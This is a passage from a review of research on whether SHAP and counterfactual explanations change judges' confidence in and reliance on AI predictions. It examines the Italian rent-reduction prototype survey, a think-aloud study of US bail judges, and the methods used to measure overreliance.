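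Schemmer and colleagues applied their measures in an experiment with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The explanations highlighted influential words, using a method other than SHAP. Relative AI reliance was 30% without explanations and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without explanations and 69% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So explanations seem to have reduced underreliance without clearly increasing overreliance, unlike in the invented example.

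These measures also miss some changes in confidence. If the judge and the model make the same mistake, a persuasive chart could make a hesitant judge confident in the wrong decision without changing either measure.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People who say they trust an AI more do tend to follow it more, but the link is weak. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between questionnaire scores and both agreement rates and switch rates, so differences in stated trust account for only about 6% of the variation in either behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, but this still accounts for only 18% of the variation.

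Part of the gap is probably measurement error. An agreement rate based on 15 cases is noisy, and noise weakens correlations, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.25. But noise does not easily explain some differences between reported trust and reliance. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as others did. In the hotel experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although people with explanations switched to correct advice more often.

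People can trust one source more but rely more on another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), based on student interviews and think-aloud recordings, reports that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to consulting the experts. A judge with a heavy caseload might similarly rely on a model they distrust.

People's confidence also doesn't always match how well they rely on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that tested three ways of helping people rely on language models appropriately. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI poorly. So if judges report more confidence after seeing SHAP charts, researchers can't infer that they will follow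 the predictions more often or more wisely.

### Comparing judges with and without explanations

In the simplest design, the same person gives a rating before and after seeing an explanation, as in the Italian survey of judges. Comparing each judge's two ratings accounts for some judges being more confident by nature. But judges also get a second look at the case before the second rating, and the extra thinking time could raise their confidence by itself. A control group that gives two ratings without seeing an explanation in between would show how large this effect is.

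A stricter control is a placebo, an explanation with irrelevant content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used one to test written summaries of SHAP values for electricity forecasts. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which received either the right summary, one written for a different forecast, or none. Average confidence was 3.95 out of 5 with the right summary, 3.90 with the wrong one and 3.81 with none, and accuracy did not differ significantly. Results from language models are weak evidence about people, but the same control would work with judges. If a chart from another tenant's case raised judges' confidence as much as the right chart, the chart's content would not explain the increase.

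Another way to account for the extra thinking time is to assign judges to groups at random. Some see the prediction alone and others see it with a SHAP chart, while everything else stays the same. The groups need to be large because judges differ from one another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues combined the advantages of both designs by randomising within each person. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews, some with explanations and some without. However, a chart seen in one case may affect how someone approaches the next, and 37 people are too few to show much about how people in general vary, even with thousands of reviews.

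Some researchers plant wrong predictions, because a good model makes too few errors to study. If a judge sees ten predictions from a model that is right 95% of the time, there will most likely be no wrong ones at all. Spillner and colleagues made their AI wrong in 4 of 15 cases, and Schemmer and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong. This gives better estimates of overreliance, but the overall accuracy then depends heavily on the mix. Here are the results if the judge in the 100-case example kept the same rates of overreliance and underreliance with better and worse models:

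| Predictions that are right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 95% | 74% | 82% |

The same change in behaviour looks harmful in a test with many planted errors and helpful when the model is very accurate. The rates would probably change too, since people who notice many errors may become more sceptical. Planted errors can also be unrealistic. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that their precomputed explanations could not reveal systematic weaknesses in the AI, and revealing these is one of the main ways a SHAP chart might help a judge.

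Researchers can calculate switch rates, weight of advice and Schemmer and colleagues' measures only if people decide before they see the prediction. An early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that deciding first reduced overreliance, but Spillner and colleagues later found that it increased overreliance and changed the apparent effect of explanations on trust. Average trust was higher with explanations than without among people who decided first (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5), but lower among people who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 versus 3.25). A result from one procedure may therefore not hold in a court that uses the other.

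### Demand effects and small samples

*Demand effects* arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, perhaps without noticing. Before-and-after surveys are especially prone to them. If a tool's developers ask a judge for a rating, present an explanation and ask again, the judge can easily guess which way the rating should move. Judges who volunteer to help with a prototype may also view it more favourably than their colleagues do. Randomised groups reduce the problem because each judge sees only one version, which makes the researchers' hopes harder to guess. Recording decisions instead of opinions also helps, though judges who know researchers are watching may still take more care than usual.

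Small samples make all these problems harder to detect. Suppose individual scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, about the same as the trust scores in the hotel experiment. With nine people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so a study could miss even a substantial effect. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues had nine people in each of eight conditions, but they designed their first experiment so that they could pool conditions and compare 36 people with 36, which would give a margin of about 0.6 points. Judges are hard to recruit, so it may be difficult to get even 36 per group.

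A small study that finds a significant effect is likely to overestimate its size. If only differences above 1.2 points count as significant, a true difference of 0.4 points reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured difference to more than three times the true one.

### When courts have no right answer to compare with

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested measures of appropriate reliance on tasks with a fixed right answer and a simple choice to accept or reject the advice. Court decisions often have no fixed right answer, and sometimes involve more than accepting or rejecting advice. In the rent case, the law may require a fair reduction without specifying the amount, so there may be no way to tell whether following the AI's figure of 40% is overreliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have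 no single objectively correct answer.

One substitute is a panel of experienced judges. Suppose five of them read the same file and order rent cuts of 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%. The model's 40% is well above the median of 25%, but it matches one judge's figure. Researchers could count it as wrong or accept any figure within the panel's range, and the measured overreliance would depend on that choice. A panel also can't show that the judges as a group are right. If they have all been too hard on tenants, a judge who correctly follows a model that recommends larger cuts will seem to rely on it too much.

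Researchers can also test overtrust without knowing the correct award. They could enter a false fact, such as an 80% loss of income where the file says 8%, and count how often judges notice it with and without a SHAP chart. Or they could give two groups of judges the same file, with a proposal of 10% for one group and 40% for the other, each with a plausible chart. The two proposals are unlikely to both be right, so if the charts made each group follow its proposal more closely, that would suggest they persuade judges without helping them tell good proposals from bad ones.

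When a judge follows a prediction that a defendant will miss court and detains them, no one can observe whether they would have appeared if released. Suppose a model rates 100 defendants as likely to miss court. The judge detains 70 and releases 30, of whom 12 fail to appear. If all 100 had been released, anywhere from 12 to 82 could have missed court, because no one knows what the 70 detained defendants would have done.

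Researchers can avoid this gap by using only past cases in which the defendant was released and the outcome is known. But judges released those defendants partly because they seemed safer, so they are not representative of everyone who comes before the court. Overreliance measured on these cases may be higher or lower than in the cases judges find hardest to decide.

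## The Italian survey that asked judges before and after SHAP

The Italian rent project produced the most direct evidence on how SHAP affects judges, because judges were among the people who rated a predicted court decision. Parton and colleagues call their prototype A.I.A.Co., short for Artificial Intelligence for contract law Against Covid-19. In a survey of 138 people, they found a "marked increase" in judges' confidence after a SHAP explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the predictions were and on what the participants rated.

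### Why there was no settled answer

During the lockdowns, many Italian businesses had to close but still owed rent. The Civil Code's explicit remedies for unforeseen events mostly end the contract, which neither side may want. Many judges therefore kept the lease in force and lowered the rent. Some reasoned that the lockdown had made it partly and temporarily impossible for the landlord to provide what the lease required, while others inferred a duty to renegotiate from the general principle of good faith.

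Some judges rejected both arguments. Parton and colleagues list Court of Rome decisions from May, July and August 2020 that support a rent reduction, and others from September 2020 and 2021 that oppose one. A judge who receives a proposal to cut the rent by 40% therefore has little settled law to check it against.

The project aimed to give judges a common reference figure and so make rulings more uniform. Parton and colleagues compare this figure to the Milan tables, which courts throughout Italy use to set compensation for non-financial harm. A judge can depart from the tables by giving adequate reasons, and the same would apply to the model's figure.

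The complete system would read the parties' written submissions, extract the relevant facts, propose a reduction and explain it with SHAP. The prototype only does the last two steps, because software that extracts facts from legal documents takes a lot of time and money to build. Parton and colleagues call this gap the project's most severe limitation. It also means the survey can't show how judges would react when the software has misread the submissions, for example by mistaking an 8% loss of income for an 80% one.

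### Training the model on invented cases

The project's lawyers chose 25 facts that might matter in a rent dispute. The team then generated 600 combinations of these facts, with rules to keep them realistic. The monthly rent had to be between €500 and €50,000, for instance, and a landlord who was a natural person could not be a public body. Software turned each combination into a short court document.

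The first of these documents concerns a shoe wholesaler in Pesaro that pays €15,400 a month in rent. Its income has fallen by 80% over eight months, and it has received neither income support nor a tax credit. The rent is the landlord's only income. The tenant asks the court for an equitable rent reduction over eight months but does not name a figure.

The team sent the documents to a panel of 30 judges, who answered with a percentage reduction. All but one belonged to the ordinary courts. The 22 who agreed to be named ranged from trainees to a judge at the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. Ten of the 22 worked at the Court of Naples, seven of them as trainees, so the panel may not represent Italian judges overall.

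The judges returned 557 answers, about 19 each, and each answer became a training case. Since each case apparently had only one answer, we can't tell from the data how much two judges would have differed on the same case. The model learned from what judges said they would do after reading a one-page summary, which may differ from what they would order after hearing both parties.

### How accurate the proposals were

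Parton and colleagues trained two kinds of model, a neural network and a random forest. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, here 100, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The researchers tested the models by *ten-fold cross-validation*, which means splitting the cases into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test. Each round used about 500 cases for training and 56 for testing.

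The researchers used an initial random forest to simplify the data. They dropped every feature with a SHAP value below 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point of rent reduction, which left 21 of the 25. Dropping such features hardly changes the proposals. But a legally decisive fact could also have a small SHAP value if it was rare in the 557 invented cases.

In the first version of the paper, from October 2022, the random forest and the neural network were almost equally accurate, with mean absolute errors of 0.1139 and 0.1135. The team chose the random forest because it was more stable, easier to optimise and less opaque, and because neural networks lose their usual advantages with so few cases. In the revised version of January 2023, the random forest's error is 0.1085.

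An error of 0.1085 means the proposal differed from the judge's answer by an average of 10.85 percentage points. For the shoe wholesaler, an error of that size would come to about €1,670 a month, or €13,400 over the eight months.

A simple baseline helps show whether the random forest's error is small. The model's base value is about 18%, which should be close to the average reduction the judges gave. A program that always proposed no reduction would then have an average error of about 18 points, because its error in each case would equal the whole reduction. The random forest's error is about 40% smaller. But always proposing the judges' median reduction would do at least as well as always proposing zero, and probably better, so the random forest beats the best fixed figure by at most about seven points.

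Some of the remaining error may come from the judges. If two judges reading the same document typically differed by ten points, no model could match individual answers much more closely than this one does. The paper has only one answer per case, so readers can't tell such disagreement from the model's mistakes. The difference matters to a judge deciding how confident to be, because a figure 11 points away from one judge's answer may still be reasonable if judges mostly disagree among themselves, but is probably wrong if they mostly agree.

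### The three features that dominate

The tenant's percentage loss of income, the amount of support received, and the monthly rent together accounted for more than 71% of the model's total SHAP weight. The size of the reduction the tenant requested was among the least important features.

Parton and colleagues write that the top three are "not surprisingly" the most relevant. The first two fit the legal question well because they describe how badly the lockdown hurt the tenant and how much help the tenant got. The relevance of the monthly rent is less obvious, since a high rent could be a heavy burden for a small shop and a minor expense for a large one. A judge might reasonably ask why the amount alone should change the percentage.

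### The survey, panel by panel

Parton and colleagues added the survey when they revised the October 2022 version after presenting the project at a conference. All 138 participants had legal backgrounds, and 67.7% of them, or roughly 93 people, were judges, legal scholars or lawyers.

Everyone considered the same invented case and answered on scales from 1 to 5. The main stages were as follows:

| Stage | What participants saw | What they rated |
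| --- | --- | --- |
| Case | An invented rent dispute and the proposed decision | The presentation of the case and their agreement with the proposal |
| SHAP | The top three SHAP features | Their confidence in the proposal |
| Counterfactuals | Three counterfactual cases | How useful these cases were |

The SHAP stage tested a much shorter explanation than the charts in the paper, one of which shows nine features. A list of three is easier to read, but it leaves out the other 18 features and doesn't let participants see that the shares add up exactly. For example, a proposal of 40% is 22 points above a base value of 18%. If every feature pushed the figure up and the top three had their usual 71% of the weight, they would account for about 16 of those points, and the participant would not learn where the other six came from.

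The counterfactual cases could help a judge see whether the model responds sensibly when the facts change. But they came after the SHAP features, so anyone rating them had already seen one explanation. The survey therefore can't show which type of explanation works better alone.

### What the judges reported

Judges' confidence increased markedly after they saw the SHAP features, while some other groups' confidence did not change appreciably. The text of the paper describes these results in words and does not give average ratings before and after, or the number of judges among the 138 participants.

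Judges were generally more positive than other participants. They gave the presentation of the case an average of 4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for all participants. They rated the usefulness of the counterfactual cases at 4.25, compared with 3.72 overall. The overall averages include the judges' scores, so the gap between judges and everyone else was larger than these differences.

The high score for counterfactuals may not predict how judges would use them, because American judges in a think-aloud study mostly ignored the ones they received.

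### Agreement is not confidence

The most serious problem is that the two ratings may not measure the same thing. According to Parton and colleagues, judges rated agreement with the proposal in the first panel and confidence in the later one. A judge's two ratings can therefore differ even if the explanation has no effect.

Suppose a judge would cut the shoe wholesaler's rent by 25%, and the model's proposal is 40%. The judge is asked how far they agree and chooses 3 out of 5, because 40% seems too generous. The judge then sees that the model relied on loss of income, state support and the rent. When asked how confident they are in the proposal, the judge chooses 4, because the model seems competent and uses sensible facts. The score has risen by a point, but the judge still thinks the right cut is 25%.

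The judges' generally high scores also matter more because the two questions were different. Judges who liked the project but disputed the particular figure could give a moderate score for agreement and a high one for confidence, so generous scoring need not cancel out in the difference between the two scores. If the survey had asked the same question twice, generous scoring would have cancelled out. It might even have hidden part of a real rise, because a judge who starts at 5 cannot go any higher.

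Conversely, a judge might agree with the 40% straight away but feel unsure about relying on software, and the SHAP features might remove that doubt. The explanation would then have raised the judge's confidence, but the first rating would not have shown how low that confidence was at first.

### Other explanations for the rise

No control group gave both ratings without seeing the SHAP features, so any change between the ratings could have causes other than SHAP, such as judges looking at the case a second time or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

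The team's hope was easy to guess, because the first version of the paper already presents SHAP explanations as a way to overcome objections to the opacity of AI. It also reports that almost all the judges the team had contacted were interested in trying the final prototype in their own offices. People who are keen to use a tool are not neutral when they assess its explanations.

It is also unclear whether the judges who labelled the training cases took part in the survey. If they did, they were assessing a model that had learned from their own answers. The three top features would then partly describe how they had decided, so they would find the explanation convincing. Judges outside the project might see the same list and wonder why the model gave so little weight to something they care about, such as the landlord's dependence on the rent.

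Confidence did not rise in some of the other groups, which counts against the idea that the procedure alone caused the rise among judges. All the groups went through the same stages, so if a second look or a wish to please were the whole explanation, confidence should probably have risen in those groups too. Judges may have responded more because they knew from experience which facts matter in a rent dispute and recognised them in the explanation. But they may have had closer ties to the project than the other participants did, which would also fit the results.

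Parton and colleagues report no significance test, so the change in ratings could also be due to chance. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of one point. With 10 judges, the average change would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a rise of half a point could easily be noise. With 40 judges, the margin would be about 0.3 points, and the same rise would be hard to dismiss as noise.

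Comparing several professions makes a chance finding more likely. If there were five groups and the explanation affected none of them, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant change is about 23%. The finding about judges would be more convincing if the team had predicted before the survey that judges would respond most, or had tested directly whether judges changed more than the other groups.

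### Whether more confidence was warranted

Even if SHAP did make the judges more confident, the survey can't show whether they were right to be. Participants saw one case, and the team did not include a proposal it knew to be wrong. Confidence might have risen just as much if the model had proposed 5% or 80% with the same three features listed beside it. The case was also invented, so there was no court ruling to compare the proposal with.

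The features give some reason for doubt, because three sensible facts have most of the influence on this model's predictions across all the cases. Their names will tend to top the list whether a proposal is good or bad, so the judge learns little about the case at hand from reading them.

Suppose two tenants pay the same rent, have lost 80% of their income and have received no support. One landlord is a large company, and the other lives on the rent. A judge might want to order a smaller reduction in the second case. If the model gives the landlord's situation too little weight, it will propose too large a reduction in that case. The top three features could still look the same in both cases, so the judge would have to notice that the landlord's situation is missing from the list.

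Still, a rise in confidence could have been an improvement. A judge who knows nothing about the model might suspect that it relies on something absurd, such as the town where the shop is. Learning that it mostly uses income loss and state support would rightly remove that suspicion. This would justify more confidence in the model in general, but not a further rise with each new case.

The survey also did not ask judges what reduction they would have ordered before and after seeing the explanation, so it can't show whether they would have relied on the proposal more afterward.

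### A second opinion

Parton and colleagues write that the model's suggested figure must be only a "second opinion" and that using the system should be voluntary. Judges would have to correct for biases and other limitations in the software, and they would remain responsible for the decision. Parton and colleagues point out that human decisions are biased too, and argue that judge and model together can overcome some of the limits of each.

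These conditions make a confident judge less worrying, but they don't remove the risk of overtrust. A judge has to suspect a mistake in the model's proposal before correcting it, and an explanation that raises confidence in every proposal would make that less likely. The judge's duty to justify the figure may not help much either, because loss of income and lack of support would be good reasons for a 25% reduction as well as for a 40% one.

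Some of the project's other aims are in tension with careful checking. Parton and colleagues hope the tool will speed up trials, a pressing concern in Italy, by giving the judge both the criteria and a proposed decision. A judge who first works out an independent figure, as the idea of a second opinion suggests, would save less time than one who starts from the model's figure.

### Publication and follow-up

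The programme of COHUBICOL (2022), a research project on computational law in Brussels, lists a presentation of the prototype on 4 November 2022, followed by a reply from Caroline Cauffman. The major revision containing the survey came two months later, and a publisher's version followed in 2024. In the abstract of that version, Parton and colleagues write that the model and the findings can easily be transferred to other civil matters, such as setting maintenance after a divorce, but they do not mention the survey. No replication or follow-up with judges seems to have appeared.

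A follow-up could reuse much of what the team has built. Researchers could ask several judges to decide each of a set of cases that were not used to train the random forest, which would also show how much judges disagree. They could then pick 20 cases in which the model's proposal was close to the judges' median and 20 in which it was more than 20 points away. A new group of judges would see these proposals in random order, half with SHAP features and half without. Each judge would write down a reduction before and after seeing the proposal and answer the same question about confidence each time. If SHAP raised confidence equally for good and bad proposals, the marked increase in the Italian survey would look more worrying.

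## Judges thinking aloud about explained risk scores

The Italian judges rated counterfactual cases as very useful, but the survey did not record how they used them. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting US state court judges to talk through invented bail cases while looking at a risk assessment and counterfactual explanations of it. The judges' remarks give some idea of what judges do with information about a model, although the explanations were not SHAP charts.

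### The Public Safety Assessment

The judges used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the American foundation Arnold Ventures developed. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the offence, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, earlier sentences to incarceration, and recent and older failures to appear in court.

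These facts are worth whole numbers of points, which convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss court if released and one for the risk of arrest on a new charge. A separate flag marks a high risk of arrest for a violent offence.

A table then matches each combination of the two scores to a recommendation, from release without conditions to detention. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose these recommendations together, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different places. A judge may therefore believe both scores but reject the recommendation as bad local policy.

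The scores deserve moderate confidence at best. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. Given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, the instrument gives the first a higher risk score about 64–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Eight judges and their cases

All eight judges worked in districts that use the PSA, four in a Mountain state and four in a Southwestern one. They had between 3 and 26.5 years on the bench, averaging 16.4. Each spent about an hour on a video call, and they completed an average of 4.4 cases each.

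Yacoby and colleagues based the cases on real ones from a county in Iowa, with invented names and dates of birth. All the defendants were men charged with non-violent crimes. For each case, the judge saw the charge, the nine facts, the scores and a recommendation from A (release without conditions) to F (no release), and chose one of the six options. The judge then saw every single change to the nine facts that would have altered the recommendation, and could revise the decision.

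The training example was a man arrested for public intoxication. He was at least 23, had been sentenced to incarceration before and had missed court at least twice in the past two years. The recommendation was D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. The counterfactual explanation listed four changes:

| If this had been different | The recommendation would have been |
| --- | --- |
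| Only one recent failure to appear | B: one phone contact a month |
| No earlier sentence to incarceration | C: one face-to-face meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending at the time | F: no release |

The first four judges got a written tutorial and some comprehension questions. The researchers did not suggest how to use the explanations, to avoid influencing the judges' behaviour. After seeing the results, they gave the other four a live presentation with concrete suggestions. For example, a judge who thought a defendant had a good excuse for missing court dates could look up what the PSA would have recommended if the defendant had missed fewer. The researchers also asked these judges to explain the counterfactuals back, and nearly all explained them well.

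### Mistaking hypothetical changes for real ones

Even so, judges in both groups almost always began by mistaking the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. If the explanation mentioned a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. One judge asked whether the defendant now had only one failure to appear. Explanations that listed some changes that would raise the risk and others that would lower it were especially confusing, because the same man could not have become both more and less risky. One judge declared an "impasse", and another asked which of the two boxes described the defendant.

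Judges who made this mistake sometimes changed their decisions to fit the supposed new facts. Yacoby and colleagues warn that in a real court, detaining someone because of a hypothetical conviction would probably violate due process.

After the researchers pointed out the mistake, the judges went back to their original decisions and ignored the explanations. So the finding that the explanations did not alter decisions describes what the judges did after being corrected, which might never happen to a judge working alone.

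The paper reports no confidence ratings, although the survey's instructions told judges to expect a question about confidence in their decisions. Two remarks come closest to evidence. In one, a judge who learned that the changes were hypothetical said they would decide the same way and be "more firmly convinced I was right". This remark shows increased confidence in the decision, but not whether the judge thought any better of the PSA.

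Another judge said that if changing a single fact made the recommendation jump very far, they would wonder what was going on with the PSA and perhaps change their decision. None of the other judges described using the explanations this way. The doubt would be only partly justified. A large jump can mean that the defendant is close to a boundary in the local table and the recommendation is less clear-cut than it looks, but the underlying risk estimate may be as good as for anyone else.

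The same judge could also imagine using the explanation at a live hearing to decide what to ask. If an old failure to appear had raised the recommendation, the judge could ask the lawyers whether the defendant had since been through treatment.

### Legal counterfactuals and model counterfactuals

Yacoby and colleagues think the judges struggled because of their legal training, not because they knew too little about statistics. Lawyers routinely use counterfactuals to compare what someone did with what they could have done instead. In a negligence case, for example, they ask whether the plaintiff would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. The explanations instead changed the defendant's past, which was fixed by the time of the arrest, to show how the model behaves. Judges see a different past as irrelevant because they are deciding about the actual defendant.

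This account fits the remarks well, but one of the paper's examples complicates it. In employment discrimination cases, courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the worker's race or gender had been different. That question changes facts about the person to test the decision-maker, much as a counterfactual explanation does to test a model. Judges can evidently reason this way when the decision-maker's conduct is the issue before them, but at a bail hearing the PSA is not at issue.

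The judges' behaviour may also have other explanations. They had just announced a decision aloud and may not have wanted to reverse it in front of researchers. They had used the PSA for some time without explanations and had their own ways of working with it. The layout may also have misled them, since the hypothetical changes appeared in boxes much like those for the real scores. Yacoby and colleagues accept that a different display or more thorough training might have changed how the judges behaved.

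### What carries over to SHAP

The initial confusion probably does not carry over to SHAP charts, because they describe the facts of the actual case. A bar labelled "two recent failures to appear" gives the judge no reason to imagine a different defendant. The chart also implicitly compares the case with the average one, but a judge can overlook that comparison without inventing any facts.

SHAP also suits how these judges read a case. Most of them said they cared more about the charge and the individual facts than about the scores, and a SHAP chart breaks a score down by fact. One judge saw a defendant aged 20 or younger with no record and only one charge, and could not see why the new-arrest score was 2. The likely reason is age, since younger people are rearrested more often, and a SHAP chart would have had a bar for it. The judge might then have had more confidence in the score, or might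 have objected to holding the defendant's youth against him.

For an instrument as simple as the PSA, though, a judge could learn nearly as much from the scoring sheet as from SHAP, and more easily. If the software fills in unknown facts at random from past cases, each fact's share of a points total is its points minus the average points for that fact. For example, if two recent failures to appear add 4 points and the average defendant gets 1 point for such failures, the SHAP share is +3.

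The judges dropped the counterfactuals when they realised that these described the PSA and not the defendant. They may also lack interest in SHAP values, which describe the model too. But this is much easier to miss in a SHAP chart, where a long bar for failures to appear looks like a measure of how serious this defendant's failures are. SHAP could therefore influence judges more than counterfactuals did, partly because nothing in the chart would prompt anyone to correct the misreading.

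A SHAP chart could also lead judges to count the same fact twice. A judge who has already weighed the defendant's missed court dates might take a long bar for them as independent confirmation, even though the bar comes from the same line of the file. The judge would then feel surer of the decision without having learned anything new about the defendant.

The only remark in the study that pointed towards lower trust in the tool was about a large jump in the recommendation. Such doubts would be less likely to arise with SHAP. In the training example, one fewer failure to appear would have moved the recommendation two steps, from D to B. A SHAP chart of the points would show that failures to appear mattered, but not how close the man was to a boundary in the table.

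### Legal experts who saw SHAP

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed SHAP charts to nine experts in European data protection law. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house adviser, not a judge, and assessed explanations of a model that had refused people credit. All nine saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole, and most also saw SHAP charts for individual applicants. The researchers interviewed six of the experts afterwards.

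The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Comments on the individual SHAP charts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two people thought the charts might be misleading. Some would have preferred plain text. The experts were about evenly split on whether the charts would help a customer contest a refusal, but most thought them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert noticed the causal problem described earlier, and suspected that people would wrongly conclude from the overall chart that they could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a current account.

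Each expert assessed explanations for one applicant whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had classed wrongly. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. State and colleagues had asked whether the explanations were clear and legally adequate, not which prediction was wrong, so the similarity is not in itself worrying. One participant said they needed the same information about the model either way. The result does show that lawyers can examine a SHAP chart closely without the quality of the prediction affecting their view of the chart.

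These experts viewed SHAP much less favourably than the Italian judges did. They had a harder task, since they looked at full charts instead of three features and had to assess them against a legal standard. They also had no part in building the system.

### When judges say they would accept predictions

Judges' general attitudes to predictive tools set the level from which an explanation could raise or lower their confidence. Fine, Le and Miller (2023), in *Content Analysis of Judges’ Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, analysed answers that 381 US judges gave in January 2020. 64% said no when asked whether AI held promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions. The judges' written comments contained 325 separate statements, of which 229 were negative and 63 positive.

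An explanation might address some of the objections. Thirty statements expressed uncertainty about the tools, and one judge asked how to weigh a tool's validity without understanding how it reaches its results. Seventy-three statements questioned the data or the programming, and 61 defended judicial discretion. An explanation would not resolve these objections, because SHAP does not correct biased arrest records, and a judge who thinks discretion belongs to judges would not give it up just because the software was easier to understand.

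The 64% figure comes from a question about bias, so a judge could answer no and still think the predictions accurate. The respondents were also volunteers from a judicial college's mailing list, and many may never have used such a tool.

Later interviews suggest that acceptance depends heavily on the task. Dhungel and Beute (2024), in *AI Systems in the Judiciary*, interviewed 20 German judges, who generally accepted AI for mass proceedings and mostly liked the idea of a database of comparable sentences, but risk assessment algorithms were controversial. Dhungel and Heine (2024), in *Cui bono?*, also drew on 20 interviews in Germany and asked whether machine decisions should take precedence if they were better than human ones. The judges disagreed with one another. Those who would still say no would not follow a prediction just because an explanation proved it right.

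For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held focus groups with 12 UK judges, including five from the Supreme Court. One judge contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, where a cheap AI tool might be good enough, with sending someone to prison or taking their children into care. Participants also saw a role for AI in recommending sentences and fair settlement amounts, the tasks closest to the Italian rent proposals. One judge was certain that a short summary of the paperwork with a suggested answer would save 10% of their time.

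These judges wanted a way to check an answer before they trusted it. Several had asked a chatbot about cases they knew well and got plausible answers that were badly wrong. One thought AI might become useful for legal research if it cross-referenced everything, so that a judge could see at once that a source was genuine. SHAP does not provide cross-references, but linking each bar in a SHAP chart to the relevant page of the file would be simple and would help a judge catch data-entry mistakes.

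Federal judges in the US have started using AI for other work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of them in late 2025. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 112 of the 502 judges replied, and more than 60% of those had used AI in their judicial work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), 22.4% used it at least weekly, and legal research was the most common purpose. Although the sample was random, judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Using AI to find cases doesn't mean that a judge would trust it to predict a ruling.

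### What judges' own accounts can't show

People are often wrong about what influences them. Several of the eight judges in the PSA study said they paid little attention to the PSA's output, but some of them also described following it. One relied mostly on the facts of the case but accepted the recommendation when it was at either end of the scale. For consistency, another tended to go along with it unless it differed greatly from their own view. Yacoby and colleagues add that judges have a motive to play down a tool's influence if they fear it threatens their autonomy or status. A judge who sincerely believes the PSA has no effect on them may also check it less carefully.

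Judges can also misremember their instructions. One said they had been asked to defer to the PSA. But at the training, which one of the researchers attended, judges were told that they kept the final say but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

An interview may not reveal what a judge uses a score for. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania, but a judge who resists a tool in general can still find a particular score convenient.

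*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reports that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites a high score when detaining someone, but ignores a low one, may sound confident in the tool while using it only to support the decision, and a SHAP chart would give that judge more to cite.

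Eight judges are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Even if 31% of all judges would revise a decision after seeing counterfactual explanations, there would be about a 5% chance that none of a random eight would do so. These eight were not a random sample, since the researchers recruited them through direct requests and referrals. They decided invented cases, with no defendant present and no consequences for mistakes.

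Thinking aloud reveals misunderstandings much better than rating scales do. A judge who mistook the counterfactuals for new facts could still have rated them very useful. The same method would work for SHAP. Researchers could ask judges to say what each bar in the chart means as they read it, and note how often they mistake a bar for a cause of offending or a measure of legal importance.

Researchers would have to vary what judges see to find out what influences their decisions. One of the UK judges in the study by Solovey and colleagues imagined giving AI assistance to a random half of judges and comparing how often each half's decisions were appealed, though others objected that collecting enough data could take 500 years. In a smaller experiment, like the one described earlier with two rent proposals for the same file, researchers could also ask judges how much the prediction had mattered.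 Comparing the judges' answers with the difference between the groups' decisions would show how far those answers could be trusted.

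## Experiments giving SHAP to other professionals

Researchers have tested how SHAP affects confidence by comparing job counsellors' and fraud analysts' decisions with and without it. Like judges, these professionals decide real cases and can overrule the model. SHAP raised their confidence in some cases and lowered it in others, and it did not reliably make their decisions more accurate.

### Counsellors at six job centres

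Wan and colleagues ran a field experiment at a public employment service in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registers there as unemployed, a counsellor must assess their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. During the experiment, the counsellor saw a model's assessment, based on 95 features, and could keep or replace it. The counsellor then rated their confidence in the final assessment, rather than in the model's prediction, from 1 to 5.

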